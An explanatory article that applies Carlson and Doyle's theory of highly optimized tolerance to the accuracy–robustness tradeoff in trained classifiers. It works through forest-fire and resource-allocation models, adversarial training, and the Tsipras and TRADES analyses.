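# Accuracy–robustness tradeoffs in trained models as optimized fragility

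## Background: tuned systems, risk minimization and robustness

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to assign labels to inputs, such as "malignant" to a photograph of a mole. Engineers judge it mainly by accuracy, the share of new inputs it labels correctly. Many accurate classifiers mislabel inputs that differ only slightly from ones they label correctly, and changing the training to reduce these errors often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers call this the accuracy–robustness tradeoff, and they disagree about its cause.

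The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed the theory of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) in the late 1990s. It describes systems that people or natural selection have tuned for high output under the hazards they expect, and that become very sensitive to hazards nobody planned for. Training a model to minimize its average error may produce the same pattern, with the training examples in place of the record of past hazards. If it does, the tuning itself causes the fragility. Otherwise, the cause lies in the data, the patterns that models pick up, present training methods or the geometry of high-dimensional inputs. Carlson and Doyle wrote about forests, networks and organisms, so applying their theory to trained models is largely an inference.

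### A forest tuned to its sparks

The forest that Carlson and Doyle use in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* to introduce the idea is a square grid of 32 by 32 sites. Each site either holds a tree or stands empty. One spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it lands on an empty site, nothing happens. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour and burns the whole connected cluster. The yield is the density of trees left after the fire, averaged over the places where the spark might have landed:

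$$Y = \rho - \langle f \rangle$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of sites with a tree before the fire and $\langle f \rangle$ is the average share that burns. An extra tree raises $\rho$, but it may also join two clusters and so raise $\langle f \rangle$.

Carlson and Doyle assume that the forester knows the probability $P(i,j)$ of a spark at each site, for instance from past fires. In their numerical example, the probability follows the tail of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve along each axis, so sparks are concentrated in the upper left corner. A spark is over 300,000 times more likely at one edge of the grid than at the opposite edge along one axis, and the probability drops even more steeply along the other.

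Suppose first that the forester ignores all this and plants each site at random with probability $\rho$. At low density the trees stand in small separate clumps, a fire burns little, and the yield nearly equals the density. At a critical density, the percolation threshold, one cluster suddenly stretches across the whole grid. (On a large square grid this happens when trees cover about 59 per cent of the sites.) The effect on yield takes two lines to work out, as Marković and Gros (2013) do in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, a review of theories of large events. Let $P_\infty$ be the share of sites that belong to the giant cluster. A spark hits that cluster with probability $P_\infty$ and then burns a share $P_\infty$ of the grid, while any other spark burns next to nothing. The average loss is therefore $P_\infty^2$, and

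$$Y(\rho) = \rho - P_\infty^2(\rho).$$

The yield of a randomly planted forest peaks near the threshold and then falls towards zero as the grid fills up, because beyond that point the loss grows faster than the number of trees planted.

Yields are much higher when trees are placed according to where sparks are likely to land. Carlson and Doyle start from an empty grid and add one tree at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield under $P(i,j)$. The percolation threshold plays no special role in this procedure, which continues past it and reaches a peak yield above 0.9 at a much higher density. The procedure checks only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found a yield of 0.904 for the optimized model on a larger 128 by 128 grid with Gaussian sparks. On an infinitely large grid,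 the peak yield would approach 1.

Unlike the random one, the designed forest has compact patches of trees separated by thin, unbroken lines of empty sites, which act as firebreaks. The patches are tiny in the corner where sparks are common and large where sparks are rare, because empty sites are limited and each one prevents more loss where fires often start. If sparks were equally likely everywhere, the best layout would be a lattice of equal cells. A forester who knew the exact site of the next spark would do best to leave only that site empty.

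In a later letter, also titled *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), Carlson and Doyle found that even small amounts of design push the grid into a HOT state. Marković and Gros describe a version of the model in which the forester compares $D$ possible positions for each new tree and keeps the best one, so a larger $D$ means more design.

Both in the first letter and in a longer paper, *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), they list four features of such a state:

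1. high efficiency, and robustness to the uncertainties that the design took into account;
2. hypersensitivity to design flaws and to disturbances that nobody anticipated;
3. specialized, structured layouts that chance would almost never produce;
4. event sizes that follow a power law, which means that the probability of a fire of size $s$ or larger falls as a fixed power of $s$, so that very large fires remain far more common than a bell curve would allow.

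Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential of the four, though it brought them to the subject. Physicists had widely attributed power laws in earthquakes, blackouts and fires to self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drift to a critical point, such as the percolation threshold, without anyone steering them. On that account, a catastrophe is a small fluctuation that chance amplified. In the designed forest, the layout makes catastrophes possible, because firebreaks stand where sparks were frequent and a rare spark elsewhere lands in a large patch without them.

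### What breaks a tuned forest

Hypersensitivity is the relevant feature for the comparison with trained models. Here, optimized fragility means sensitivity to unplanned conditions caused by tuning for the planned ones. Carlson and Doyle give two demonstrations.

One weakness of a designed forest is a gap in a firebreak. If a single tree is added to a site that the design left empty, a fire on one side can spread to the other and burn both patches. A randomly planted forest has no such weak spots, and small changes to it don't alter the distribution of fire sizes.

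The other leaves the forest unchanged and moves the sparks. If sparks fall uniformly over a layout optimized for Gaussian sparks, the frequency of a fire grows in proportion to its size, $f(c) \sim c$, where $c$ is the size of the cluster that burns. A uniform spark hits each patch in proportion to its area, so the largest patch, which the design could include only because sparks almost never fell there, becomes the most likely to burn. In an invented example, one patch covers half the grid and one in a thousand of the planned sparks hits it, so the average loss from that patch is 0.0005 of the grid per spark. Under uniform sparks, half of them hit it and the average loss rises to 0.25. Random forests yield far less to begin with, but they are immune to this kind of change because, on average, one part of a random forest is like any other.

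A forest can suffer from over-tuning even if the spark distribution never changes. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) let 1,000 small forests of 16 by 16 sites mutate, reproduce and compete under one fixed distribution. For half of them, fitness was the yield after a single spark in each generation. For the rest, it was the yield averaged over every possible spark. Zhou and colleagues nicknamed the two groups hares and tortoises. Sparks rarely landed in one corner of the forest, so selection on single sparks seldom penalized hares for losing their firebreaks there. The hares grew denser than the tortoises and usually crowded them out. When a spark did land in that corner, the hares' yield fell below 0.4, the level at which a forest died, and almost the whole population died apart from a protected remnant. The tortoises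 had kept a firebreak there and survived.

In this model, a forester can avoid such disasters by giving up very little yield. Newman and colleagues replaced plain yield with a risk-averse utility, $u(s) = (1-s)^\alpha/\alpha$, where $s$ is the share of the forest that burns. Setting $\alpha = 1$ is equivalent to maximizing yield, and lower values weigh large losses more heavily. On their 128 by 128 grid, the yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 at $\alpha = -3$ and to 0.888 at $\alpha = -5$, while fires that destroy everything disappeared. They conjecture that the smaller patches of the risk-averse design would also limit the damage from a breached firebreak or a new pattern of sparks, but they did not test this, and they warn that the loss in yield could be larger in other models.

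Carlson and Doyle describe the model as "at best remotely connected with forest management". Real fires also follow a power law, but Newman and colleagues put the slope of the cumulative distribution at about −1/2 for real forests, much flatter than the −3/2 in the optimized model. Carlson and Doyle care more about the pattern, which they see in engineering and biology generally. A computer network copes with the loss of a router but can go down because of a software bug, and an organism that is robust in most respects can be hypersensitive to a change in one gene. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002) they made the stronger claim that a system's intricate internal structure and its "robust yet fragile" external behaviour are not accidents of evolution or engineering and inevitably go together.

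### Training as risk minimization

A classifier is trained on $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. The usual theory assumes they are drawn independently from one distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which represents the population of cases the model is meant for. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, which number in the millions or billions in a large neural network. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction. The loss is near zero if the model gives the correct label a high probability, and large if it confidently gives a wrong one.

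Ideally one would choose the parameters with the smallest expected loss over all of $\mathcal{D}$, a quantity that statisticians call the risk. Nobody has access to all of $\mathcal{D}$. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) therefore uses the average over the examples at hand:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In practice a computer does this by gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how the average loss on them would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch, often for hundreds of thousands of steps.

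The formula depends only on the model's losses at the training examples, so two models with the same losses there score equally, whatever they do on other inputs. Engineers often add a penalty on large parameters or enlarge the data with shifted and mirrored copies. Which of the equally well-fitting models training produces then depends on these additions and on the details of gradient descent.

Standard accuracy is the share of correct answers on unmodified test data, which come from the same distribution as the training data but are held out of training. It estimates how well the model will do on new data from that distribution. It is the closest equivalent in machine learning to the forest's yield under the planned sparks, though accuracy counts right and wrong answers, while the training loss is a smoother quantity.

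### Robustness to a stated set of changes

Robustness needs a further ingredient, a statement of which changes the model is supposed to withstand. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains every altered version of the input $x$ that an evaluation allows. For images the most common choice lets each pixel value move by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, independently of all the others:

$$S(x) = \{x' : |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j\}$$

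On small colour photographs, researchers often set $\varepsilon$ to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that a person barely notices. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of $S(x)$, and so even under the worst allowed change. Since $S(x)$ includes the unaltered input, robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy. A model that classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but can be made to misclassify 500 of those by allowed changes, has a standard accuracy of 95 per cent and a robust accuracy of 45 per cent.

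An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Evaluators look for adversarial examples with an attack, a search procedure that starts from the original input and increases the loss while staying inside $S(x)$. An attack may miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy it measures is only an upper bound, which a stronger attack can lower. Other methods prove that no point in $S(x)$ changes the model's answer, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

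Adversarial training builds the worst case into the training objective. In place of each example it uses the perturbed version with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

This is a min–max problem, with one optimization nested in another. For each batch, the training algorithm first holds the parameters fixed and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, limits each pixel's total change to $\varepsilon$, and repeats this several times. It then holds the altered images fixed and updates the parameters to lower the loss on them. With ten inner steps, each update takes eleven passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. The procedure makes the model more robust to changes in the chosen set $S(x)$, but the objective does not account for changes outside it.

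For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ and the model predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. The worst change moves each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, against the sign of its weight if the label is $+1$ and with it if the label is $-1$. Either way, this reduces the margin, the label times $w \cdot x$, by $\varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. Adversarial training of such a model is therefore ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every margin. Deep networks have no such formula, so the search is necessary.

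### Worst cases, noise and natural change

People use the word "robust" for at least three different things, and a model can have one of them without the others.

A worst-case perturbation is the change in $S(x)$ that does the most harm, as selected by a person or a search procedure. Robust accuracy measures how well a model resists such changes. A change counts however improbable it is, so the model fails on $x$ if even one change in $S(x)$ causes an error.

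Random corruption is damage that does not depend on the model, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy image compression. Evaluators usually add it to the test images by computer at several levels of severity, then report the average accuracy. Such corruption may alter an image far more visibly than an adversarial change does, but it is not chosen to cause errors. In the linear classifier above, random changes to the pixels push the score up about as often as down and mostly cancel, whereas in the worst-case change every pixel pushes the score the same way. Good average accuracy under noise is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy in the worst case.

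Natural shift occurs when a model is used on data from a different source, without anyone altering the inputs. It is a form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, a model trained on web photographs may be used on images from a warehouse camera, or customers may change their habits from one year to the next. Such a shift has no $\varepsilon$, because the new inputs are not altered copies of the old ones, and the only direct way to measure its effect is to collect and label data from the new source. Natural shifts also differ in what they change. The new scanner changes how the images look but not the diseases. If a disease becomes more common, the proportions of the labels change, though each patient's image may look the same as before. If doctors redefine a diagnosis,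 the same image can require a different label.

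## The case that training produces optimized fragility

The forest in Carlson and Doyle's model burns badly under sparks the design didn't plan for, because the designer put its few empty sites where sparks were common. A few lines of algebra reproduce this result using only hazards, a limited resource and an average loss. The training of a machine-learning model can be described in the same terms.

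### Dividing a limited resource

Suppose a system faces several kinds of hazard, and hazard $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$. The designer spends an amount $r_i$ of some resource on protection against it. If the hazard occurs, the loss is $l_i = 1/r_i$, so doubling the protection halves the damage. With a total resource $R$, the designer's problem is

$$\min_{r} \; \sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_i = R.$$

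To solve it, add $\lambda(\sum_i r_i - R)$ to the expected loss, where $\lambda$ is a constant to be found (a Lagrange multiplier), and set the derivative with respect to each $r_i$ to zero. This gives $-p_i/r_i^2 + \lambda = 0$, so $r_i = \sqrt{p_i/\lambda}$. The value of $\lambda$ that uses up the whole resource then gives

$$r_i = R\,\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}.$$

At the optimum, a little more protection would reduce the expected loss equally wherever the designer added it. A hazard that is 100 times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage when it occurs.

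The square root comes from the choice of loss. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, use the more general loss $l_i = \frac{\gamma}{d}(r_i^{-d} - 1)$, where $d$ is the dimension of the space in which damage spreads and $\gamma$ is a constant, and find that $r_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+d)}$. With $d = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss is $1/r_i - 1$, which gives the same square-root allocation as $1/r_i$.

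As an example, take three hazards with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and one unit of resource. The square roots are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, so the tuned shares are about 0.703, 0.222 and 0.074, and the three losses are 1.42, 4.50 and 13.49. The expected loss is

$$0.90 \times 1.42 + 0.09 \times 4.50 + 0.01 \times 13.49 \approx 1.82.$$

An equal split loses 3 whichever hazard occurs. If the probabilities reverse, so that the hazard that was rarest occurs 90 per cent of the time, the tuned allocation has an expected loss of about 12.6. The table also includes an allocation halfway between these two, with shares proportional to $p_i^{1/4}$.

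| Allocation | Shares of the resource | Expected loss as planned | Expected loss if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Halfway | 0.53, 0.30, 0.17 | 2.06 | 5.55 |
| Fully tuned | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 1.82 | 12.56 |

The last stage of tuning lowers the planned loss by 0.24 and more than doubles the loss after the reversal. A reversal is an extreme case, but the tuned allocation already does no better than the equal split if the rarest hazard's share rises from 1 to about 11 per cent and the most common hazard's share falls by the same amount.

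### From hazards to training examples

Empirical risk minimization can be written in nearly the same form. Sort the training examples into kinds, for instance photographs of moles by type of lesion. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of examples of kind $i$ and $L_i(\theta)$ the model's average loss on them. Then, exactly,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_k), y_k\big) = \sum_i \hat p_i \, L_i(\theta).$$

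Training frequencies thus correspond to the spark probabilities, and error on test data corresponds to the burnt area. The resource would be the model's capacity (the range of patterns it can represent) or its smoothness (a limit on how sharply its output changes between neighbouring inputs). If either is scarce, training should devote most of it to the common kinds of input. Inputs that never occur in training, such as deliberately altered images, have $\hat p_i = 0$, so the allocation formula gives them no resource.

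The match is exact in the limit as $d$ approaches zero, where the loss that Manning and colleagues use becomes $-\gamma \log r_i$ and the best allocation becomes proportional to $p_i$. They describe their model as generalizing Claude Shannon's theory of data compression, in which frequent symbols get short codes. The negative logarithm is also the usual training loss for classifiers and language models. When a language model predicts the next word after a phrase, the resource is the total probability of 1, which the model divides among the possible words. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text. For three words with the probabilities above, this loss is 0.36 (in natural logarithms), against 1.10 for a uniform guess. It rises to 4.36 if the frequencies reverse and the predictions stay the same.

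This is an unsurprising kind of optimized fragility, because any forecaster who has learned the old frequencies correctly will do badly when those frequencies reverse. It does not explain why a barely visible change to one image defeats a classifier.

Outside this special case, the mapping is an inference by analogy and is imprecise in several ways. The forester has an explicit model of hazards, whereas empirical risk minimization has only a finite list of examples, and its formula has no term for blur, noise or an attacker.

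Scarcity is also less obvious in a large network, which can fit all its training data. $L_i$ is then close to zero for every kind of example, so the model need not do worse on one kind to do better on another. Any tradeoff would then have to concern the model's behaviour between training examples, where smoothness may be scarce.

Different kinds of input also do not compete for capacity the way hazards do in the allocation model, where the fixed total is the only link between hazards and protection against one does nothing for another. A network that learns to detect edges from common photographs can use the same detectors on rare ones. If this sharing is strong, more training on common cases lowers the loss on rare cases, which is the opposite of what the allocation model implies. Finally, the law $l_i = 1/r_i$ describes how barriers divide a space. No comparable law ties a network's error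 to its capacity, so one can carry over the direction of the effect but not the square root.

### Who makes the comparison

Few authors connect HOT with machine learning explicitly. The most formal attempt is a master's thesis from the University of Vermont. Dewhurst (2018), in *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems*, treats Carlson and Doyle's forest, the placement of public facilities and supervised learning as cases of one problem:

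$$\max_S \int p(x)\,\pi(S(x))\,dx \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int f_i(S(x))\,dx = K_i.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of an event at $x$, $S(x)$ is the resource placed there, $\pi$ is the net benefit, and each $f_i$ measures a quantity whose total is fixed at $K_i$. In the forest, $S$ describes the firebreaks, and in learning it is the fitted function. Dewhurst's example is the support vector machine, a classifier usually trained under a limit on the size of the fitted function. This limit takes the place of the fixed stock of firebreaks. Dewhurst suggests that physical design could borrow methods from learning algorithms, and vice versa. A large network trained with little or no such limit fits the scheme less well.

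Dewhurst also shows that optimizing for the wrong distribution can make the expected cost infinite. In his numerical example, the assumed and true distributions are both bell curves, and the cost diverges as the true standard deviation approaches twice the assumed one. The tuned allocation puts almost nothing in the far tails, where the wider curve places enough events for the losses to add up without limit. The cost stays finite on a bounded domain, so the infinite result does not carry over to an image classifier, whose pixel values are bounded and whose error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The example is also a toy allocation problem, not a trained model. In the same setting, Dewhurst finds that a designer who updates the estimated distribution as events arrive can recover the best allocation even from a very wrong start, provided the true distribution stays the same.

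*The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025), a blog essay, applies the theory to present AI systems. Companies train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. According to the essay, this is done "ad infinitum to force them to operate in a HOT state". The essay argues that a chatbot's polished conversational surface hides a great deal of complexity, and that the language that makes the surface useful also gives attackers a way in. It offers no data and doesn't explain how to measure whether a chatbot is in a HOT state.

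Other writers make similar but distinct claims. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, connects Doyle's work on engineering architectures with the densely connected networks of machine learning, but he describes a different mechanism, in which a system that corrects its components' errors reduces the pressure on each component to perform well, so the components may become less reliable. The wiki entry *Doyle's catch* describes the gap between an idealized demonstration and the real world, which is a warning more about testing than about tuning.

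Several papers on AI take their vocabulary from Nassim Taleb, who calls a system antifragile if stress improves it. Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, removed parameters from image classifiers and labeled those parameters fragile, robust or antifragile according to whether performance fell, held steady or rose. Retraining only the robust and antifragile parameters improved accuracy on attacked images in some of the networks. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI safety needs an antifragile perspective, recommends learning from near misses and simulated disasters because real disasters are too rare to supply enough data. In the allocation model, this amounts to raising $p_i$ for the rare hazards, so the designer still tunes the system, but for a wider set of conditions.

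### Four predictions

If training does produce optimized fragility, four things should follow.

1. Under a change that nobody planned for, closely tuned models have a higher loss than less tuned ones.
2. Failures gather where the training data were sparse.
3. Repairing a weakness costs accuracy or moves the weakness elsewhere.
4. The sizes of failures have a heavy tail, like the sizes of fires in the designed forest.

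The prediction about tuning concerns the loss after a change, not how much the loss rises. A model that falls from 95 to 80 per cent accuracy drops further than one that falls from 85 to 78 per cent, but it is still more accurate afterwards. In the worked example, the ranking reverses and the best allocation becomes the worst.

*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018) reports an experiment that shows part of this pattern. The researchers trained a four-layer network on photographs of house numbers, once with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and once without. On 1,000 test images, the network with weight decay was 90 per cent accurate and the other 94 per cent. Galloway and colleagues then attacked both networks with increasing strength and measured how many bits of information the predictions still carried about the true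 labels. When the attack aimed each digit at one particular wrong label, the information fell by at most about 0.50 bits in the network with weight decay and 0.75 bits in the other, and it fell more gradually in the first. Strong enough attacks brought the accuracy of both to zero. The less accurate network was more tolerant, as the theory predicts, but the experiment covers only one small network and one dataset. The paper cites no work on HOT.

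However, closer tuning may not always do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. If very large discrepancies are fairly common, optimizing the measure can work against the goal. If training loss is the measure and performance in use is the goal, over-tuning should backfire in some applications and not in others.

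The prediction about sparse data is a weak test by itself, because any learning method does worse on cases that were rare in its training data. HOT also predicts that the loss on rare cases should rise as the model improves on common ones. Adversarial examples are hard to reconcile with the prediction about sparse data, since an attacker can start from an ordinary photograph of a kind that is common in the training set. If the altered photograph counts as sparse because no training image contains the same pattern of pixel changes, then almost every possible image lies in a sparse region, and the prediction excludes hardly anything.

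Suppose the designer in the worked example raises the rarest hazard's share of the resource to one third, which cuts its loss from 13.49 to 3, and divides the rest as well as possible. The expected loss rises from 1.82 to 2.37, and the loss from the middle hazard rises from 4.50 to 6.24. This is a simple case of conservation of fragility, the claim that reducing sensitivity to one kind of disturbance must increase sensitivity to another. The tradeoff in this example depends on the total resource being fixed. With about 26 per cent more resource, the designer could make the same repair without increasing the losses from the other two hazards. Evidence that larger models or more data allow repairs without increasing other losses would therefore count against a fixed limit, though not against the rest of the theory.

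### The sizes of failures

This allocation produces the heavy tail because, with $l_i$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_i}$, the probability of a loss falls as the inverse square of its size. In the example, losses of 1.42, 4.50 and 13.49 have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, so each rough tripling of the loss makes it nine or ten times less likely. For a general dimension $d$, Manning and colleagues find that the share of events of size $l$ or larger falls as $l^{-1/d}$, if the data contain enough closely spaced sizes. In two dimensions the exponent is −1/2, which they say agrees well with data on wildfires. The steeper exponent of −3/2 for the optimized grid comes from a version of the model with dense firebreaks.

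Testing this on trained models requires a measure of failure size, and a misclassified photograph has no obvious equivalent of a fire's area. One could use the loss on each test example, the length of a run of wrong answers or the number of people one fault affects, but these might have quite different distributions. Such measurements appear to be scarce for trained models, and there is no well-established finding either way.

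The heavy tails that researchers do report in neural networks are in the parameters. The weights of a layer form a matrix, whose spectrum shows how strongly the layer responds to different patterns of input. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a heavy-tailed spectrum in a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, with no clear cutoff between signal and noise. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) describes a proposal that the power-law exponent of such a tail is negatively correlated with performance on new data. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, so on that account a heavier tail in the weights is a sign of a good model and does not indicate how bad the model's failures are.

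People who work on self-driving cars also use "long tail" to mean the many rare situations on the road. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that these will always be a safety problem and that rarity is no excuse for ignoring them. That claim is about the frequencies $p_i$, not how much damage each failure does. A car could meet thousands of rare situations and fail mildly in all of them.

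Good data on failure sizes would still be hard to interpret. Marković and Gros explain that a log-normal distribution, in which a quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve, can look like a power law over a limited range. Telling them apart takes large datasets that span several orders of magnitude. When other researchers re-examined published power laws with stricter methods, they found that some were log-normal or exponential. Even a confirmed power law would not show that HOT was the cause, because self-organized criticality and other mechanisms also produce power laws. The absence of a power law would not rule HOT out, since Manning and colleagues note that a cost function that weighs large events heavily can cut off the tail of the size distribution in a system that is still highly tuned.

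## The case that the data force a tradeoff

In the allocation model, fragility comes from scarcity, but some researchers think the conflict between accuracy and robustness in classifiers does not depend on scarcity. In their view, the distribution of inputs and labels may rule out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust, however large the model and however many examples it learns from.

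### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The usual example is a distribution that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, designed to be simple enough to analyse by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input consists of $d+1$ numbers, or features. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a bell curve with variance 1, whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

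$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Other researchers have since used the same model for classifiers that face several kinds of perturbation at once.

Take $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95 per cent of the time. The sign of any one weak feature matches the label only about 51 per cent of the time, but the average of 10,000 of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.01$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the sign of this average is right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

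Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by at most $\varepsilon = 0.06$. The attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature if the label is $+1$ and adds 0.06 if it is $-1$. This moves the mean of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so their average typically lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1 per cent. The shift is only about a seventeenth of the ordinary noise in a weak feature, and it is far too small to reverse the first feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. The averaging classifier's accuracy is 50 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and 97.7 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

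### A limit on every classifier

The same attack limits every classifier, not just the one that averages. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is at least $2\eta$, and the attacker shifts each weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label and leaves the first feature alone. The weak features of altered inputs labelled $+1$ then have the same distribution as those of unaltered inputs labelled $-1$, and vice versa. So when an altered input and an unaltered input look the same but have opposite labels, any classifier gets one of them wrong.

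A compact version of the proof by Tsipras and colleagues turns this into a bound. Say that the weak features point to the label whose distribution they follow. Let $e_s$ be the probability that a classifier answers against the weak features when the first feature points the same way as they do, and $e_o$ the probability that it does so when the first feature points the opposite way, both averaged over the two labels. In unaltered data the weak features always point to the true label, so answering against them is always an error. Under attack they always point to the wrong label, so answering against them is always correct. The first feature agrees with them with probability $p$ in unaltered data and $1-p$ under attack. Therefore

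$$\text{standard error} = p\,e_s + (1-p)\,e_o, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)\,e_s + p\,e_o.$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, each coefficient in the formula for accuracy under attack is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the matching coefficient in the formula for standard error. A classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a standard error of at most $\delta$, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

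With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so each point of standard accuracy above 95 per cent lowers the bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 95 per cent standard accuracy can have at most 95 per cent robust accuracy, and the classifier that reads only the first feature reaches this bound. At 96 per cent standard accuracy the bound is 76 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 19 per cent.

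The proof makes no assumption about the classifier's form, size or training. More data do not help either, because the bound concerns the distribution itself. In the example, the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the most accurate one possible given full knowledge of the distribution, combines the weak features with the first one. It is right about 99.95 per cent of the time, but only about 0.6 per cent of the time under attack. Tsipras and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Schmidt and others, in which robust learning takes many more examples than ordinary learning but unlimited data yield a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

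In a linear classifier, a weak feature with weight $w > 0$ adds $\eta w$ to the margin on average, and an attacker can subtract $\varepsilon w$. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\eta$, the feature lowers the average margin under attack, so adversarial training sets its weight to zero. Tsipras and colleagues prove a version of this for support vector machines with $\eta \geq 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \leq 0.975$. Ordinary training gives standard accuracy above 99 per cent and robust accuracy below 1 per cent when $\varepsilon$ is at least $2\eta$. Adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only the first feature, with both accuracies equal to $p$.

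This is optimized fragility, though Tsipras and colleagues do not mention Carlson and Doyle's theory. As in the allocation model, the last few points of accuracy gained by tuning cause most of the loss in robustness. The allocation model's tradeoff comes from a limited resource, but this one arises because accuracy and robustness require opposite answers to inputs that look the same, so extra capacity does not help.

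### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two ways in which a classifier can fail under attack. It may get the unaltered input wrong, or it may get that input right but change its answer somewhere within the attacker's reach. The share of inputs in the first group is the natural error, which is one minus standard accuracy. The share in the other group is the boundary error, because these inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. No input belongs to both groups, so

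$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$, the robust error, is one minus robust accuracy. For the example with 10,000 weak features and $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the errors are:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| First feature only | 5% | 0% | 5% |

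Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler example. Inputs are spread evenly along the line from 0 to 1, and the label switches between negative and positive in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs and never changes its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50 per cent. No classifier can have a robust error below 50 per cent. Each input in a negative stripe has a positive input exactly $\varepsilon$ to its right, and an attacker can move the negative input onto the positive one. To be right on both, the classifier would have to give that point two different labels.

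### An adjustable weight

The split suggests that an engineer could decide how much each kind of error should count. Training cannot minimize the error rates directly, because the number of errors does not change smoothly with the parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each term with a smooth loss and prove that, for any distribution of two-class data, the sum of the two smooth terms bounds how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. Their training method, TRADES, minimizes a practical version of this sum:

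$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the largest difference between the model's output on the original input and its output on an altered version, so minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$) sets the balance between the two terms. In the stripes example, the solution approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier as $\beta$ goes to zero and the constant classifier as $\beta$ grows without limit.

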